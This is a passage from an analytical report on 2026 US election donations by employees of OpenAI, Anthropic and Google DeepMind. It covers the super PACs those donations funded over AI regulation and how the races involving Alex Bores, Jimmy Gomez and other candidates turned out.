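| OpenAI | Alex Bores's campaign | 16 | $86,000 |
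| OpenAI | Scott Wiener's campaign | 17 | $93,000 |
| Anthropic | Public First | 5 | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | Dream NYC | 1 | $790,000 |
| Anthropic | Alex Bores's campaign | 45 | $254,000 |
| Anthropic | Scott Wiener's campaign | 34 | $200,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Public First | 1 | $250,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Scott Wiener's campaign | 4 | About $19,000 |
| Google DeepMind | All federal races, including the two rows above | Not stated | At least $320,000 |

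The gifts listed for Anthropic's staff total about $3.4 million, almost six times the $584,000 listed for OpenAI's. Most of that gap comes from a few people. Five Anthropic employees gave the $2.2 million to Public First, and a sixth, the machine learning researcher Daniel Ziegler, gave the $790,000 to Dream NYC. These six gave 87% of the Anthropic total. Cerón Uribe's two super PAC gifts make up 68% of the OpenAI total, and the software engineer Kate Woolverton gave 78% of the DeepMind total.

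Without those large gifts, Anthropic's staff gave about two and a half times as much as OpenAI's, mainly because Anthropic had more donors. Employees who gave to Bores gave similar amounts on average, $5,375 at OpenAI and $5,644 at Anthropic, both close to the $7,000 limit.

OpenAI staff also backed Wiener, even though the company's leaders had publicly opposed SB 1047, his earlier bill to regulate AI labs. Altman's own donations were small and do not clearly align him with Brockman. He gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who introduced a bill on secure AI development in 2026, and OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000.

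### Matching donors to employers

No company reports what its staff give, so every total rests on the employers that donors name in FEC filings. It also depends on which recipients journalists include, how recent the filings are and whether the donors described their jobs correctly. Four counts of OpenAI staff's hard money, the capped gifts that go straight to candidates, show how far the results can diverge:

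| Count | Recipients included | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's article on hard money | All federal campaigns | To March 31, 2026 | More than $300,000 |
| Transformer's tracker | Bores, Wiener and Haley Stevens | Filings available on June 4 | $103,550 |
| Transformer's analysis, reported by Fearn | Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel | Filings available in mid-July | About $220,000 |
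| Mission Local | Bores and Wiener | To June 30, 2026 | $179,000 |

The total with the earliest cut-off date is the largest because it includes the most candidates. Transformer found 162 donations by OpenAI staff to campaigns of every kind. Its tracker covers only races in which AI money plays a part, and in early June it showed just 37 gifts to Bores and Wiener. About two thirds of the $300,000 probably went to other candidates, and some of those donors may not have had AI in mind. The proportion was similar at Anthropic, where staff had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March, including about $296,000 to Bores and Wiener.

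Timing explains most of the difference between Transformer's June count and Mission Local's. Transformer had found eight OpenAI donors to Bores and nine to Wiener by June 4, while Mission Local found 16 and 17. Many of the additional donors must have given in the last weeks before Bores's primary on June 23, unless Mission Local matched employer names more loosely.

The $41,000 difference between Mission Local's total and Fearn's is harder to explain. All of it may have gone to Rutinel, a Colorado candidate whom Mission Local did not count, but that would have required at least six OpenAI donors, since the legal maximum is $7,000 each. Double counting could explain some of the difference. Transformer also lists $14,000 from Alexander Turner, a Google research scientist, to Bores, and two donations of $7,000 to Wiener, one under "Alexander" and one under "Alex." Both totals are exactly twice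 the legal maximum, as is the $14,000 that Cerón Uribe appears to have given Wiener. This repetition is more likely to come from a quirk in the records than from two donors independently breaking the limit.

Errors in donors' listed employers can cause donations to be counted under the wrong company. Transformer's June list puts Todor Markov's $10,700 in donations to Bores and Wiener under OpenAI, but he signed a petition in July as an Anthropic employee. He may have changed jobs in between, or he may be the donor who, according to Transformer, left for Anthropic in 2024 but was still listed at OpenAI in filings. If he is that donor, about a tenth of the OpenAI money on the June list should be counted under Anthropic.

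Former employees among the donors are easy to overlook. Fast Feed's copy of the Wired article lists David Farhi as a donor. Farhi, a research manager, left OpenAI in 2025 after seven years, and he is presumably the former employee in Wired's count of Guardrails Alliance's supporters.

DeepMind staff donations are the hardest of the three to count, because staff may list "Google" as their employer. Transformer's total for all of Google was $274,451, less than Mission Local's for DeepMind alone. Transformer's list includes $21,000 that Woolverton gave to three candidates but not her $250,000 gift to Public First, which would make its total the larger of the two. Mission Local is right to say "at least", because its figure could omit any DeepMind researcher who wrote only "Google".

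### How few people gave

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. In July, Palazzolo, who maintains an organization chart of OpenAI for The Information, still put the number at roughly 4,500. The seven current employees who gave to Guardrails Alliance were about 0.16% of that workforce.

A slightly larger group gave directly to candidates. According to Mission Local, OpenAI staff made 33 donations to the Bores and Wiener campaigns. Six people on Transformer's June list gave to both, so the donations probably came from fewer than 30 people, or about 0.6% of the workforce. The 45 Anthropic employees who gave to Bores were 0.9% of that company's staff, based on a headcount of 5,000 from PitchBook (2026), a research firm that serves investors. At OpenAI, 0.36% of staff gave to Bores.

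These percentages understate participation somewhat. Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving unless they are permanent residents, and AI companies recruit worldwide. Gifts of $200 or less and gifts to non-profits do not usually appear in public records. But even if only half of OpenAI's staff could legally donate, the known donors to Bores and Wiener would be little more than 1% of those eligible.

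The donors are a small and unrepresentative sample of OpenAI's staff. All four named donors to Guardrails Alliance work on safety or on AI's harms, and Transformer found that many of OpenAI's largest donors to candidates seemed to work in related areas. Transformer also links the giving to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Several discussion threads on LessWrong, a forum popular with effective altruists, urged readers to support candidates such as Bores and Wiener. Sixteen donors who read the same forum and perhaps know each other are weaker evidence of opinion at OpenAI than sixteen employees picked at random. Transformer is well placed to describe this network because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy whose employees also gave to the two candidates.

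The donors' pay also affects how much their donations show about their views. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported that the British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 people, mostly in salaries and share awards. A few very large awards can raise such an average, and few British staff can give in American elections, but Transformer also describes packages in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars as common at AI companies. For an engineer who earns $500,000, a $5,000 gift is 1% of a year's pay, so it shows a preference but not how strong it is. Cerón Uribe's $400,000 to two super PACs is much better evidence of conviction, but it doesn't show how strongly his colleagues feel.

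The direction of the gifts is more informative than their number. At least seven OpenAI employees gave to Guardrails Alliance, while Transformer's June list shows only one, company president Brockman, giving to Leading the Future. The size of Brockman's gift may explain some of this imbalance. An employee who agreed with him had little reason to add $5,000 to his $25 million, while one who disagreed could make a visible difference to a new committee. The donations are therefore good evidence of organized opposition to Leading the Future inside OpenAI, but they can't establish whether most of the other 4,500 people there shared it.

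### Petitions reached more of the staff

Letters attract a wider group than donations do because signing is free and open to foreign nationals. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter calling for limits on military uses of AI, similar to those Anthropic was insisting on. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported an early count of more than 40 signers from OpenAI and more than 160 from Google. Forty people is about 0.9% of OpenAI's staff.

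A petition in July did much better. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signatory list on July 28, when it had 1,134 names:

| Company | Signers | Approximate share of staff |
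|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 7% |
| Google | 191 | 0.1% of parent company Alphabet |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated |

OpenAI's 330 signers outnumbered its known Guardrails Alliance donors 47 to one. The signers included Jason Wolfe and Julie Steele, but also a labor economist, a designer and engineers who install OpenAI's products for customers. Concern about the pace of AI development extended beyond safety researchers. A few days later, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, put the total across all companies at 1,324 signers.

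The petition is poor evidence of dissent, however, because OpenAI employees who signed it were agreeing with their company. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed it. OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei both signed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

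A signature also doesn't show support for Guardrails Alliance's program. The signers wanted an international framework because no company can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors. Someone can hold that view and still want Congress to override state laws such as the RAISE Act.

An anonymous survey of a random sample would measure staff opinion much better than donations do. AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in AI, has invited staff at six leading companies to complete an anonymous survey and promised a report. No results appear to be public. AIWI says it will not compare or rank the companies, so its findings may not show whether OpenAI's staff differ from Anthropic's. Participation is also voluntary, and staff already worried about their employer have the most reason to take part.

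### Party loyalty or AI policy

Critics could object that the donors are politically unrepresentative, and the filings partly support this. Bores, Wiener, Rutinel, Warner and Stevens are all Democrats. The staff who gave to Guardrails Alliance chose a group run by Democratic operatives who had attacked the Trump administration on the day the group launched. A Republican engineer at OpenAI who wanted strict safety rules might have found nothing on that list to support.

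Support for Bores and Wiener is limited evidence of partisanship, because they were running in Manhattan and San Francisco. A Democrat was going to win either seat, so even a donor who cared only about AI policy would have backed a Democrat. Some donors give across party lines. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who once worked at OpenAI, has given to both the Republican and the Democratic super PACs in the Public First network. Anthropic's new employee-funded PAC, AnthroPAC, had collected $119,019 by the spring and expected to support candidates of both parties. An individual can give such a PAC at most $5,000 a year, so at least 24 employees must have contributed.

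Rank may matter as much as party in how Google employees donate. Bores, Wiener and Rutinel received 71% of the money on Transformer's Google list, mostly from engineers and researchers. Six people gave $18,500 in all to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, and four of them listed themselves as executives or vice presidents. Their reasons may have been unconnected with AI, since Google has many interests in Washington. Still, the senior managers on the list gave to different politicians than the engineers did. A larger survey of executives' donations could test whether the split at OpenAI is part of a pattern.

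Leading the Future answered its critics in a statement to Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*. It said AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should focus on "building a broad coalition for action." By then the network had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. It is right about the 60 votes, and this is a fair challenge to donors who give only to Democrats. But a broad coalition can just as easily pass a weak law, and the OpenAI donors objected to what they thought the network wanted, not to its work with both parties.

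### Insiders' knowledge and their freedom to speak

Sneha Revanur of Encode sees the gifts as a warning from the people who know the technology best. But alignment researchers have no special expertise on the political question of whether a state law, a federal law or a voluntary agreement would work best. Turner, who resigned from DeepMind in July over its AI contract with the Pentagon, gave a more specific reason than most. He told Mission Local that he donated partly because no US law requires AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government, a claim readers can check for themselves.

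Revanur also read the split more favorably, telling Fearn that the donations were a sign of a company where people can openly disagree with those in charge. The donors' willingness to be named supports this, as does the company's policy of leaving staff free to give, but neither shows that everyone at OpenAI feels as secure. On the July petition, 267 of the 1,134 signers withheld their names, even though most worked for companies that had endorsed it. Some may have been more afraid of online abuse or visa problems than of their managers.

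Zhao Li, who studies companies' political activities at New York University, attributes the donors' confidence to their considerable power in the labor market, where their talent is hard to replace. "The employees at OpenAI are not blindly following what their employers are doing," Li told Mission Local. But Li described the donors as a subset of workers with strong opinions, money to give and, presumably, job security.

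*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the same power across the industry. Competition for the best researchers raised some pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. Researchers said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers, and at the last minute the company backed a California bill on independent audits. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly criticized its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

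An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Sources close to the companies said executives had also responded to public anger and safety incidents, and now preferred shaping rules to resisting them. These pressures all pushed in the same direction in 2026, so no one can say how much of the change the researchers caused.

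A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. The complaint is useful evidence of the researchers' influence, because the source had no reason to flatter OpenAI's staff by exaggerating their power.

On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Nothing connects the firings to political donations, which California law protects much more strongly than leaks. But that distinction might not reassure colleagues who are deciding whether to speak up.

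Employees' bargaining power has little to do with donations. A researcher can press the company by threatening to join a competitor, and the threat works just as well without a $5,000 gift to a super PAC. Brockman had told staff weeks before the donations became public that he had no plans to give again. Employees also have very unequal bargaining power. OpenAI could replace a recruiter or an office manager within weeks, though either may hold the same views as a star researcher.

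### When executives give

"Contributions by top executives can pose a serious risk to a company," Bruce Freed told Fearn. Freed is president of the Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit that wants companies to disclose and oversee their political spending. He argues that boards should consider the damage to a company's reputation when an executive's personal politics overlap with the company's business or the rules it faces.

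Brockman's giving closely fits that description. It caused a dispute with staff and was still producing awkward headlines in October, when Rozen's report appeared. These events support Freed's warning, though he could be expected to stress the danger because his organization campaigns for more oversight of political money.

Amodei's $1 million to Public First would need a board's attention under the same test, since Anthropic could gain or lose a great deal from AI regulation. It has caused less trouble because Anthropic openly funds the same network, so nobody has to guess whether his politics match the company's. The risk at Anthropic is instead that opponents can describe the gifts from Amodei, his staff and the company as a single campaign for rules that suit Anthropic, even if each person decided independently.

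Freed's concern applies only weakly to the researchers. Cerón Uribe cannot change OpenAI's policy, and legislators are unlikely to mistake his views for the company's.

### Wealth on both sides

Large gifts from safety-minded staff raise some of the same concerns as gifts from executives. Few Americans can give $200,000 to a super PAC, and a voter in Manhattan has as little say over a San Francisco engineer's gift as over a venture capitalist's $25 million. Both Brockman and the researchers also owe much of their wealth to the growth of AI companies, and Mission Local expects many more staff to become very rich as OpenAI and Anthropic aim for trillion-dollar valuations.

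Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, defends such giving as a counterweight. He told Curi that he began donating because politicians might stay silent if a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" threatened to attack them. If one side has already spent millions, refusing to respond leaves that side unopposed. The drawback of this argument is that either side can use it, and Leading the Future's leaders also presented their group as an answer to powerful opponents.

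By mid-October the safety side as a whole no longer had less money than its opponents. Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million during the election cycle. By Citation Needed's count, Leading the Future's affiliates made $37.6 million of independent expenditures over the whole 2026 campaign, including the final weeks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the $48 million includes individuals' donations, but they suggest that the safety side had far more money than a few engineers could give. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million across its super PAC and non-profit, and the $215,000 from OpenAI's current staff was less than 2% of that. According to Fast Feed, the group also expected to disclose a gift from John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had criticized the firm's use of Leading the Future to intimidate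 politicians.

An OpenAI researcher who owns shares in the company and donates to support stricter rules on it may be acting against their own financial interest, while an executive who funds opposition to costly rules stands to benefit. That is a good reason to find the researcher more believable. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's staff, because strict rules may burden their company less than they burden its competitors. Sincerity also doesn't make donors equally influential, since someone with $790,000 to give can affect an election far more than someone with $79.

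How the money reaches politics matters more than whether the donor is an executive or an engineer. The law limits every donor to $7,000 per candidate in direct contributions, so Brockman could have given Bores's opponent no more than Gabriel Wu gave Bores. Most voters can't afford even that, but it takes many such donations to make a large sum, and the 16 OpenAI employees who gave to Bores contributed only $86,000 in total. Donations to super PACs have no cap. Anyone who objects to the Brockmans' $25 million because of its size also has to object to Cerón Uribe's $200,000, though less strongly, since it is 1/125 of the amount.

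## How the money was spent and how the candidates fared

OpenAI staff and the super PACs they funded put more money behind Alex Bores than behind any other candidate, and he narrowly lost his primary in June 2026. Guardrails Alliance then opposed five candidates in the November elections. All five lost, though its advertising probably did not change the outcome of any of these races.

### Why Leading the Future opposed Bores

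Bores, 36, has represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly since 2023. He trained as a computer scientist and worked for the data company Palantir. He quit during Donald Trump's first term, citing concerns about the company's work on immigration enforcement, according to *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). When Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire, Bores ran for his seat in New York's 12th district, which covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country.

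Leading the Future pledged in November 2025 to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that the group called this payback for his work on the RAISE Act and promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians elsewhere who did the same. The group had accepted the modified version of his bill that became law, so its campaign against him makes sense mainly as a warning to other legislators.

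The district was a strange place to deliver that warning, because Bores's main rival, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. If Bores lost, the district would probably send another supporter of state AI rules to Congress. Brad Carson, who co-leads the Public First network and was spending heavily for Bores, called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said before the vote, "We win either way."

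Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future argued that Bores was the candidate an AI company had bought, because Anthropic and its investors were paying for his support. Other candidates repeated the charge. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, told Bores at a debate that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Bores replied that the contest was between two ideologies, not two companies, and that teachers, tech workers and activists had joined his side after the industry threatened him.

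### Who spent the $27 million

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts AI-related spending on the primary at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The table breaks this down, using figures from Politico for the largest groups, Fearn for Dream NYC and Mission Local for Guardrails Alliance.

| Source of the money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network | Supporting Bores | About $12 million |
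| Chris Larsen, cryptocurrency billionaire | Supporting Bores | About $3.5 million (pledged) |
| Dream NYC | Supporting Bores | About $2.48 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Supporting Bores | Nearly $300,000 |
| Leading the Future network | Opposing Bores | About $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | Supporting Lasher | $10 million |

The first four rows total about $18.3 million, which fits Politico's figure of "more than $18 million" and is close to Rogelberg's. Public First's share is the least certain. Sledge found that the two big networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, which would leave about $13 million for Public First, but Stan puts its spending at about $15 million.

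Only part of Public First's money came from Anthropic, although many reports describe it as Anthropic's. Carson told Brown and colleagues that the network had raised $30 million from non-governmental organizations before Anthropic gave $20 million. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the network's non-profit from using its gift on elections. This condition limits election spending less than it appears to, because the non-profit can spend Anthropic's money on other work and more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

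Guardrails Alliance supplied about 1% of the $27 million and Dream NYC about 9%. Guardrails Alliance had little time to do more because it launched only five days before the vote. By June 30 it had raised about $742,000 and still had nearly $400,000 unspent, so most of what it had spent went on Bores.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe's two super PAC donations totaled $400,000. Even if all of it had gone to ads for Bores, it would have paid for about 2% of the outside support he received. Sixteen OpenAI employees also gave Bores a total of $86,000 directly, but his campaign would have been almost the same without any money from the company's staff.

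Accounts of the race often omit Bloomberg's $10 million because it had nothing to do with AI. The money must have gone to an outside group, since the law caps direct gifts to a candidate at $7,000. It was more than Leading the Future spent on its whole campaign against Bores, and it helped the only candidate who could beat him.

### Why the totals for the attack on Bores differ

Published figures for the spending against Bores range from $6 million to nearly $10 million, mainly because they date from different points in the race. Super PACs report large independent expenditures within a day or two, so the running total rose throughout the spring. According to Transformer's tracker, Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate that paid for the attacks, reported payments of $256,692, $83,799 and $50,000 on March 16 and another $79,641 on March 27.

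| Figure | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $7.6 million | Spending against Bores | Mid-June |
| $8.6 million | Spending against Democrats by all tracked AI groups | June 22 |
| $8 million | Leading the Future's spending against Democrats | Summer |
| More than $8.1 million | Spending against Bores | November |
| $10 million | Amount pledged against Bores | Before the campaign |

A few weeks before the primary, the filings added up to $6 million. This total is easy to confuse with the spending of one Public First affiliate, which had spent more than $6 million in Bores's favor by mid-June.

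Of the higher figures, the $8.6 million comes from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker that also covers Meta and Public First, so its total for attacks on Democrats may include races that didn't involve Bores. Bores often mentioned the $10 million that the industry's donors had pledged to use against him, which a reader could easily mistake for money actually spent.

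Amended filings can also inflate a total, because the FEC keeps both the original and the corrected report, and the same advertisement can be counted twice. Transformer's tracker automatically replaces the old version.

Leading the Future spent an estimated $8.1 million to $8.2 million against Bores, about four fifths of the $10 million it had promised. Citation Needed put the group's spending against Democrats at $8 million in the summer and $8.2 million by December, and Bores was the only Democrat the group attacked.

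### Lasher's win and what each side made of it

Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote. Bores came second of five candidates, within a few thousand votes of Lasher, and Schlossberg finished a distant third.

Supporters of AI regulation argued that the attack had backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash almost won him the race. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also quotes Calvin as saying that Leading the Future did not celebrate because it knew it was not responsible for the result.

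The rise in the polls is evidence that the backlash helped Bores, but it could have had other causes. A state legislator running for an open seat usually starts out little known, and Bores later benefited from $19 million of advertising. He might have risen just as far with that advertising if nobody had attacked him. Leading the Future's silence is even weaker evidence. It could equally reflect embarrassment about the winner, who supports a moratorium on new data centers as well as the RAISE Act.

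The attack did bring in money for Bores, and the evidence for this is much better. Larsen said his decision to spend "resulted directly" from what he called OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates. Carson's network exists because of Leading the Future. Leading the Future's opponents spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as it spent against him.

Leading the Future's $8 million of negative advertising may still have lost Bores the few thousand votes he needed, even allowing for some backlash. Bloomberg's $10 million or factors unrelated to advertising could also have made the difference. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win anyway.

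Carson described the loss as "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory," because the race had shown how much money the safety movement could raise. He also said pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future, though others credit OpenAI's own employees. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, was unimpressed and told Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

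Kovacevich has a point about Public First, which wanted to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation. But his own side also had little to celebrate. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from them. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, since Lasher might do the industry more harm.

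The $27 million had very little effect on AI policy, judging by who won the seat. Donors to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC preferred Bores, but he lost to Lasher, who had backed the same law. The donors still had some reason to care which of the two won, because Bores had technical knowledge and a personal commitment to the subject that Lasher may not match.

The attack had mixed results at best as a warning to other politicians. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign of that kind, and it didn't. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores later told The Intercept the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

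### The five candidates Guardrails Alliance opposed in November

In October, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of digital, YouTube and streaming television ads against three candidates. Curi's report on the announcement did not break down the spending by race, but an equal split would have been $400,000 each. The group later opposed two more candidates.

| Candidate | Race | Guardrails Alliance's plan | Industry support | Result |
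|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana, 1st district | Part of the $1.2 million | $590,428 from American Mission | Lost |
| Jay Feely (R) | Arizona, 1st district | Part of the $1.2 million | $600,000 announced for his primary | Lost |
| Jimmy Gomez (D) | California, 34th district | Part of the $1.2 million | Backed by Leading the Future | Lost, 40.8% to 59.2% |
| Jon Husted (R) | Ohio, Senate | Added after October 7 | Cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million against his opponent | Lost to Sherrod Brown |
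| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, 1st district | Added after October 7 | Backed by Leading the Future | Lost |

The $1.2 million was about a tenth of the $11.7 million that Guardrails Alliance and its non-profit had raised by mid-October.

Husted was a less natural choice than the other four, who all had Leading the Future's backing. His most important industry support came from cryptocurrency companies, which had helped unseat Brown in 2024. According to White, they now spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, more than 50 times the total Guardrails Alliance announced in October.

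Gage lists the group's record as five for five. She lists Tomorrow Together, the other super PAC that attacks candidates backed by the AI industry, as six for six. She adds these together to get "11 for 11," but Husted appears on both lists, so the two groups opposed ten candidates.

### Four Republicans in a Democratic year

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in November, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the swing. One way to try is to look at how other Republicans did when AI groups treated them differently. The rows below use the candidates she names, some of whom appear in more than one row.

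| What an AI group did | Republicans who won | Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance opposed them | 0 | 4 |
| Tomorrow Together opposed them | 0 | 6 |
| Leading the Future backed them in competitive races | 0 | 3 |
| Public First backed them | 1 | 4 |
| Alliance for a Better Future backed them for the Senate | 0 | 3 |

Public First, a network that wants stricter AI rules, supported five Republicans. Guardrails Alliance did not attack any of them, yet all but Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator, lost. The Democrats Public First supported won. Party therefore predicted these results much better than candidates' positions on AI did.

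Leading the Future's three Republicans in competitive races all lost, although Guardrails Alliance opposed only Flint and Buckhout. It did not oppose Darline Graham, who was running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her loss suggests that the ads may not have been what defeated the other two, but one race in a different state cannot settle the question.

Local results fit the same pattern. Donaldson (2026) reports in *Ohio GOP endures bruising election night, after years of decisive wins* that Republican candidates in Ohio lost "all the way down the ticket." Candidates for offices that no AI group cared about lost on the same night as Husted, so his defeat does not need a special explanation.

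Arizona Republicans also did badly in the election. The conservative group Turning Point USA had promised to build a "red wall" there and in two other states, but it lost almost every prominent race. According to Political Wire's *Turning Point USA Bet On the Midterms and Lost* (2026), its leaders blamed Trump's unpopular war with Iran and pointed out that Republicans without their support lost by similar margins. The leaders had an interest in blaming the war, but their comparison is sensible and applies equally to Feely.

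All four Republicans targeted by the ads could also plausibly have lost without them. On the morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a known result and found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine. If each of the four Republicans had the same 75% chance of losing, all four would lose about 32% of the time even if the ads had no effect. The true probability is higher, because a national swing pushes close races in the same direction. The estimate is rough, partly because Husted's race is probably among the twelve.

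The ads may still have moved some voters in every race, and a few hundred thousand dollars goes further in a House district than in an Ohio Senate contest. In Montana, Guardrails Alliance may have offset much of American Mission's spending on Flint. But Flint was running as a Republican in a year when that was enough to lose, and there is no good evidence that he would have won without the ads.

### Why Jimmy Gomez lost

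A swing between the parties could not explain Gomez's defeat, because both candidates in his race were Democrats. He had represented a Los Angeles district stretching from Koreatown to Eagle Rock since 2017. Angela Gonzales-Torres, a 31-year-old democratic socialist who had never held elected office, beat him by more than 18 points in the count Los Angeles County released the next day.

Rep. Jimmy Gomez already looked weak in the June 2 primary, four months before Guardrails Alliance bought its ads. *31-Year-Old Democratic Socialist Defeats Rep. Jimmy Gomez* (2026) reports that he took 46% of the vote and Gonzales-Torres took 30.7%, so more than half of the voters chose someone other than their congressman. California sends the top two candidates to the November election regardless of party.

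If the same people had voted in both elections, winning over everyone who supported an eliminated candidate in June would have given Gonzales-Torres 54%. She got 59.2%, so she would also have had to take about five points from Gomez. The November electorate was larger and the real movement of votes was more complicated, but the arithmetic indicates that Gomez lost some of his June supporters.

An ethics investigation is the most likely reason. CNN reported in June that the House Ethics Committee was investigating allegations of sexual misconduct against Gomez, and the committee confirmed this in August. He acknowledged "personal mistakes" outside his marriage but said that any relationship was consensual and that he had broken no House rules, according to the New York Post's *Democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres unseats Jimmy Gomez in LA House race*. The investigation was still open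 when people voted.

His connection to former congressman Eric Swalwell probably made this worse. Gomez chaired Swalwell's campaign for governor until April, when he stepped down and said Swalwell should leave the race because of allegations against him. *Newcomer Gonzales-Torres defeats incumbent in California's 34th Congressional District race* (Rynning, 2026) describes the two as close allies. Gonzales-Torres reminded voters that Gomez had asked Swalwell to leave the race "so there can be full accountability," and she could now apply the same standard to Gomez.

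She also had the support of the Los Angeles branch of the Democratic Socialists of America and the group Justice Democrats. She had led a neighborhood council in the district and ran on taxing billionaires and getting big money out of politics. In a district this liberal, a challenger from the left can attract Democrats without asking them to vote for a Republican.

Guardrails Alliance's message suited that campaign unusually well, because voters who already disliked billionaires' influence had a reason to care that AI investors were supporting Gomez. Gonzales-Torres had pledged to refuse super PAC money, so it was somewhat ironic that a super PAC was advertising against her opponent.

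To decide the race, the ads would have had to switch about one voter in eleven from Gomez to Gonzales-Torres in less than four weeks. Online campaigns costing a few hundred thousand dollars rarely have an effect close to that size. The scandal, the primary result and the challenger's own appeal explain the margin much better.

The timing also makes the win look less impressive. Guardrails Alliance announced its ads seven weeks after the ethics committee confirmed its investigation, and nearly six weeks after the election website Ballotpedia listed the race as a battleground. By then it was clear that Gomez might lose. A group can inflate its win record by opposing candidates who are already vulnerable, just as Fairshake did by backing safe winners.

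Guardrails Alliance could fairly say that it had limited money and sensibly spent it where an incumbent was vulnerable. But other Democrats might take its threats less seriously if they notice that Gomez had many other problems.

### Wiener and Rutinel

Of the three candidates Cerón Uribe gave to directly, Bores lost, and Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel won seats in Congress. Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, will represent San Francisco, and Rutinel will represent Colorado's 8th district. Seventeen OpenAI employees had given Wiener $93,000.

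Public First supported both men. After the New York primary, Carson named Rutinel's race as one where he would welcome another expensive fight with Leading the Future, because he thought the contest over Bores had drawn attention to AI safety. Rutinel's race did not become a fight on that scale.

Staff donations probably did not decide either election. Wiener's district was certain to elect a Democrat, and Rutinel ran as a Democrat in a year that favored the party. The direct gifts may matter more after January, since both new members will know who supported them early. Both had favored AI regulation before the donations arrived, so the gifts do not explain those positions, but they may make the new members more willing to listen to the donors about the details of a bill.

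### Leading the Future in competitive and safe seats

Leading the Future lost all three general-election races that Gage classifies as competitive. Graham's race was by far the most expensive. The Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline," a nickname that served the same purpose as a Guardrails Alliance ad but that no super PAC had to pay for.

The network's reported spending on Graham also varies by source. Stan gives $4.8 million, while the FEC records that Gage used in early November showed $3.2 million. Stan also reports that the group spent about $10 million on the general election, "mostly on safe seats," a common description of its strategy. This is surely true by number of races, but it can be true by money only with the lower figure for Graham, because $4.8 million for her and $590,428 for Flint would already be more than half of the total.

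Leading the Future also supported Feely and Gomez, but Gage does not count them among the three defeats. The reason in Feely's case is probably that the $600,000 was for his primary. Including both would raise the group's losses to five.

The industry network's best result outside the safe seats was in Florida's 25th district, where it supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz. He beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First, in the closest the two networks came to a direct contest in November. The result may also simply reflect that Democrats were winning close races, whichever network paid for their ads.

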